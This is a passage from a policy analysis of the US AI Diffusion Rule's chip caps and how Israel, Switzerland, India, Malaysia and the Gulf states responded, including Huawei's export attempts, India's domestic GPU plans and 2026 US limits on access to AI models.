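The contract ended on 30 June 2025, about seven weeks after the Commerce Department announced the withdrawal, according to Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2025). At the agreed rate, nearly four months of lobbying would have cost at most about $120,000. Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2026) does not list SECO among the firm's foreign clients for the second half of 2025. Switzerland regained its chip access without being promoted to Tier 1. As with Israel, nothing suggests that its lobbying caused the withdrawal.

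Tariffs then dominated relations between Switzerland and the United States. In November 2025 the two countries issued a joint statement on a framework for a trade agreement. The Swiss Federal Council's *Declaration by Switzerland*, dated 29 June 2026, sets out what Switzerland intends to do next under that statement. It covers product testing bodies, car standards, medical devices and public procurement, but not chips or export controls. The omission is weak evidence about American intentions, because the document lists only Swiss commitments, but Switzerland no longer had a chip cap to negotiate away.

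### Quantity or rank?

Both countries asked for exemption rather than a larger quota. Eliabayev told the Knesset members that Washington might double Israel's cap in return for assurances, but the subcommittee still called for Tier 1 status. SECO's contract does not mention doubling the cap. Tier 1 status would also have removed the limit on quantity, so it is unclear from the requests alone whether rank or quantity mattered more to the two countries.

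Israel's objection was clearly to its Tier 2 rank. The two officials who knew most about the country's needs, Katzir and Dvir, both said that the number of chips was not the main problem. Katzir had an interest in sounding reassuring, since the hearing was partly about his programme's performance, but the subcommittee's own target for a supercomputer would also have fitted within the cap.

The Swiss response was more mixed. Parmelin mostly asked why Switzerland was in Tier 2, while CH++ and the researchers worried about running short of chips. They had more reason to worry than the Israelis did. The two countries had the same cap and similar populations, but Alps alone contained about as many advanced chips as Katzir estimated Israel used in two years. Even so, the Swiss fears were mainly about later years and future machines. The rule's withdrawal removed the cap for both countries, but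 BIS never publicly answered Parmelin's question.

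## Whether Tier 2 countries turned to Chinese or domestic chips

Opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule predicted that it would drive friendly countries away from American suppliers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote of the Tier 2 countries that "it's obvious where they will be forced to turn", meaning China. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, he compared the danger to the rapid rise of Chinese 5G equipment a decade earlier and listed Switzerland, India and Israel among the friends of the United States in the capped group.

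Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), published ten days after the rule, predicted that capped countries would build supply chains designed to stay outside American jurisdiction. It said India, Israel, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates could invest in them, and also predicted closer technology ties with China.

Smith had a commercial interest, since the rule would have limited how much Microsoft could build in each Tier 2 country. He wanted to drop the quantity limits but keep the security standards for data centres, which a company of Microsoft's size could meet more easily than a local rival. His prediction could still have been right, but only if the cap left a country short of chips, Chinese companies had enough good chips to sell, and the country's government was willing to annoy Washington by using them.

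### Which countries would have run short

The cap never took effect, so no country ran short of chips because of it. It would probably have constrained India in 2026 or 2027, while Israel's expected needs mostly fitted within it. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks Malaysia as the hardest-hit country. Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the same rough figure as for Reliance's planned site at Jamnagar, that portion could hold about 800,000 chips, or sixteen times the country cap.

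Part of this demand came from China. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. ByteDance can get Huawei's chips in China, so presumably it went to Malaysia for Nvidia's. A Malaysian data centre with Huawei chips would have been much less attractive to it.

The UAE was in a different position because chip exports to the Gulf had needed American licences since 2023. The rule would have made purchases easier for small buyers there. CSIS also thought Emirati companies had a good chance of becoming validated end users.

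The rule discouraged companies from switching to Chinese chips. Validated end users could not depend on advanced Chinese chips, so a company that used Huawei chips to cover a shortage would have risked losing its best route to more Nvidia chips.

### How much Huawei had to sell

Huawei, which makes Ascend AI chips, was the obvious Chinese alternative. CSIS judged that Huawei and other Chinese firms could not replace Nvidia in the short term, because Huawei was at least one to two generations behind in performance and manufacturing.

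Huawei's first known offers abroad were small. In July 2025, two months after the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. According to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*, Huawei was offering the Ascend 910B, an older model, in the low thousands and had not completed any deals. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips* adds Malaysia and names the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI in the UAE as a possible customer. Emirati interest was limited. Even if Huawei had sold 3,000 of these chips to one country and each had matched an H100, they would have come to only 6% of the country cap.

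Huawei had trouble supplying customers for much of 2025 because of American sanctions. It planned to make about 600,000 of its better 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Much of that output would probably go to Chinese companies, which have limited access to Nvidia's chips. Malaysia's planned data centres alone could have used all of it. A large-scale turn to Chinese chips was therefore hardly possible in 2025, even if governments wanted one.

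### Malaysia's Huawei announcement

Malaysia came closest to fulfilling Smith's prediction, but only for about a day. On 19 May 2025, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said in a speech that Malaysia would be the first country to use servers with Huawei's Ascend chips "at national scale". Malaysia planned to install 3,000 units by 2026, and the Chinese company DeepSeek would make one of its models available there, according to the Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2025).

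Her office retracted the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation, The Vibes (2025) reported. On 21 May the trade ministry said the project was a private initiative involving the local firm Skyvast, and not part of any agreement between governments, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). But in the same statement the ministry reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right to formulate its policies in line with national interests", as quoted in The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025).

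The system described in the speech may have used very little hardware. Teo said eight Ascend GPUs powered the initial system, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia’s MITI says govt not involved in AI project*. Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. Both statements can be true if Skyvast borrowed the chips or got them from someone other than Huawei.

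The cap is a poor explanation for the project. Teo spoke six days after the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Skyvast and Huawei could have planned the system while the cap was still expected, but a cap of 50,000 chips would have allowed a buyer to get eight, or even 3,000, from a non-Chinese supplier.

Teo's office gave no reason for the retraction, but it may have been a response to an American warning. That same month, the Commerce Department had warned companies about using Ascend chips anywhere in the world, according to The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*. American controls also reach foreign-made chips, so Washington could treat the use of a Chinese chip in a Malaysian data centre as a possible breach. A government that sponsored 3,000 such chips would have risked a dispute. Malaysia was also trying to attract far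 larger investments that relied on American chips, including a $4.3 billion partnership between Nvidia and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

Malaysia may have more reason to consider Huawei chips now than in 2025, because the November 2026 rule extended licence requirements to Malaysia and Huawei plans to raise its output. The requirement is two weeks old, too recent to have had a visible effect.

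### The Gulf deals

The UAE and Saudi Arabia looked to American companies for far more chips than the cap would have allowed. Around the time of President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, they struck deals with Nvidia and AMD for more than a million chips, about ten times their combined country caps.

In July the Commerce Department still had not approved the shipments under these deals, according to the Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Some Trump officials argued for approving them quickly because Huawei was making offers in the region and could lock in customers. Others worried that large exports would benefit Beijing and wanted stricter security conditions first. The possibility that the Gulf states would turn to China therefore helped them in Washington, even though Huawei had only a few thousand chips to offer them. By August 2026, some Emirati buyers no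 longer needed a licence.

Saudi Arabia stayed open to both American and Chinese chips for longer. Its government has worked with Huawei on AI for years, and in July 2025 it was unclear whether the Saudi data and AI authority would buy Huawei's 910B chip. But a state-backed Saudi AI fund had already said it would give up Chinese technology if the United States asked, according to The Exchange Asia. This suggests that at least part of the Saudi state valued American chips more than its ties with Huawei.

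### India's plans for its own GPU

Israel's defence ministry planned to buy chips earlier in response to the rule, and Switzerland hired lobbyists to regain full access to American chips. India also wanted to keep buying from Nvidia, but it had the clearest plans for a chip of its own.

India was interested in designing processors before the rule. On 11 January 2025, two days before BIS issued it, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, launched a processor and two development boards from the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a state research body. The Pioneer's *Computing, tech advancement core building block for India to become developed nation* (2025) describes uses such as smart meters and wearable devices, which need far less computing power than an AI chip provides.

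At the World Economic Forum in Davos later that month, Vaishnaw said India was exploring whether it could develop a GPU within three to five years, as part of a plan for 25 home-grown chipsets. Storyboard18, which reported the interview, did not connect the plan with the American rule. On 4 February he gave the same timescale and mentioned starting from an open-source or licensed design, according to Daily Excelsior's *India may get own GPU in 3-5 years* (2025). These remarks came soon after the rule, but Vaishnaw was also promoting a semiconductor programme that was already under way, so they were not necessarily a response to it.

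A more ambitious project became public in June, after the rule's withdrawal. Das (2025), in *India Eyes 2030 Date for Top-End GPU Line*, reported from interviews with officials that C-DAC had $200 million to develop a GPU from scratch by 2030. The chip would use a 2-nanometre manufacturing process, which C-DAC expected the best Nvidia chips to use by 2028.

One C-DAC official did link the project to American policy, calling an executive order by President Biden "a wake-up call" in Outlook Business' *India Fast‑Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch*. The article describes the order as a warning that the United States could restrict chip exports to countries such as India during a conflict. That does not sound much like the AI Diffusion Rule, which was not an executive order and would have limited sales in peacetime. The official or the article may have been describing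 the rule loosely, in which case the remark is evidence that the rule strengthened India's motivation, but not that India would have had no GPU project without it.

C-DAC's chip would make India less dependent on Nvidia, but it would not give India the independence that Brookings had in mind. C-DAC plans to have the Taiwanese company TSMC manufacture the chip, because India has no factory that can. TSMC relies on American technology, so American export controls could still reach an Indian GPU made in Taiwan, and Washington would keep much of its leverage. India hopes to make 3-nanometre chips by 2032 and 2-nanometre chips by 2035, according to Outlook Business' *India Targets 2nm Chip Manufacturing by 2035 Under Semicon 2.0*.

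In September 2026 researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi announced that they had designed a small GPU, which Rediff's *IIT Delhi Breakthrough* (2026) calls India's first working GPU. In October a government board agreed to provide 1.3 billion rupees to BigEndian Semiconductors, a Bengaluru company developing an AI chip, according to IANS's *Govt extends Rs 130 crore support to BigEndian* (2026).

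India still has no chip that could replace Nvidia's in a large data centre. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reported that S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said on 4 November 2026 that developing an Indian GPU would take about 24 months. The government plans to develop it under the next phase of its semiconductor programme to rely less on foreign chipmakers, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). That sets a target of late 2028, which is at the early end of Vaishnaw's original range but less impressive against the timetable in Peddie's *India planning a GPU*, which had India demonstrating a GPU in 2025 and starting production by 2029.

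India still buys American chips and plans to have its own GPU at the end of the decade. It has also involved Nvidia in its plans. In January 2026 Vaishnaw met a team from the company to discuss "sovereign GPUs" and making Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers in India, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw meets NVIDIA team on sovereign GPUs* (2026). Nvidia says that E2E Networks, one of the firms the Indian press had expected to suffer under the cap, is building a cluster of Nvidia's B200 systems in Chennai.

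### Closer to Washington, but hedging

CSIS had suggested that Tier 2 countries might, instead of joining Tier 1 or moving closer to China, together develop a less advanced set of AI technologies that was good enough to give them some independence from Washington. India's behaviour in 2026 partly fits this description, since it has looked for ways to depend less on American technology while also joining American initiatives.

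In June 2026 Krishnan's ministry led India's delegation to a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build supply chains for AI and semiconductors outside China's control. In talks there, India raised its worry that sudden American restrictions could cut off AI systems it already used, and the Americans gave the assurance of continued access that Krishnan later described. He also said that countries should not depend too heavily on any one source of technology (Patel, 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). At the summit, 35 countries signed a joint statement supporting wider access to computing power. Like the trade framework that India and the United States announced in February, it is a statement of intent.

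Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability*, also from 2026, argues that Indian firms are already adapting to the risk. Nvidia's chips tie their users to Nvidia's software, but the article says Indian defence technology firms are writing "chip-agnostic" software that can run on older processors or future Indian chips. It says there is no desire in India to switch to Chinese hardware.

The article names no firms, so it is hard to judge how common this is. It blames slow and unpredictable American licensing, and notes that BIS lost a fifth of its staff in a year. Licensing delays and unpredictability may well affect defence equipment, but they are a weak explanation for a shortage of AI chips, because ordinary Indian buyers have not needed a licence for those since the rule was withdrawn. Price and the government's wish for Indian technology could explain the same choices. Software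 that runs on any chip also runs on Nvidia's, so a firm can write it as a precaution without buying less American hardware.

### The 2026 dispute over AI models

In mid-2026 the United States gave India a new reason to worry about American restrictions by limiting foreign access to two AI models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Indian users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5, the more advanced model, remained available only to the original members of Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted partners. India was not among them, though it wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in critical software.

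The IT ministry kept asking for access and started testing the software with other models. Krishnan said these were 60% to 70% as capable as Mythos, and that India "cannot wait for that process" (Gupta, 2026, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*). The ministry also sped up work on Indian models. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told the newspaper that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment" or at least transparent rules. In April 2025, India had reportedly considered asking for similar treatment on chips.

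Brad Smith also criticized the new restrictions, telling Fortune (2026) in July 2026 that American AI policy had become "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan without such rules. He had objected to the numbers in the AI Diffusion Rule too, but companies could at least use them to plan.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, so Washington could cut off Indian users' access to the models while Indian companies kept importing Nvidia's GPUs. The restrictions on the models also came more than a year after the Commerce Department abandoned the chip caps, so they are not evidence of what the caps would have done.

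Some Indian companies responded by looking at Chinese technology. Gupta reports that they were increasingly evaluating the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the firm AI&Beyond, pointed out that these were much cheaper to run, but warned that Washington might see widespread use as a political signal. Companies that switch may be slow to return, because they would have to repeat their testing and regulatory certification. Gupta reports only that companies were evaluating the models, not that they had adopted them, and a company that adopted one could still run it on Nvidia's chips.
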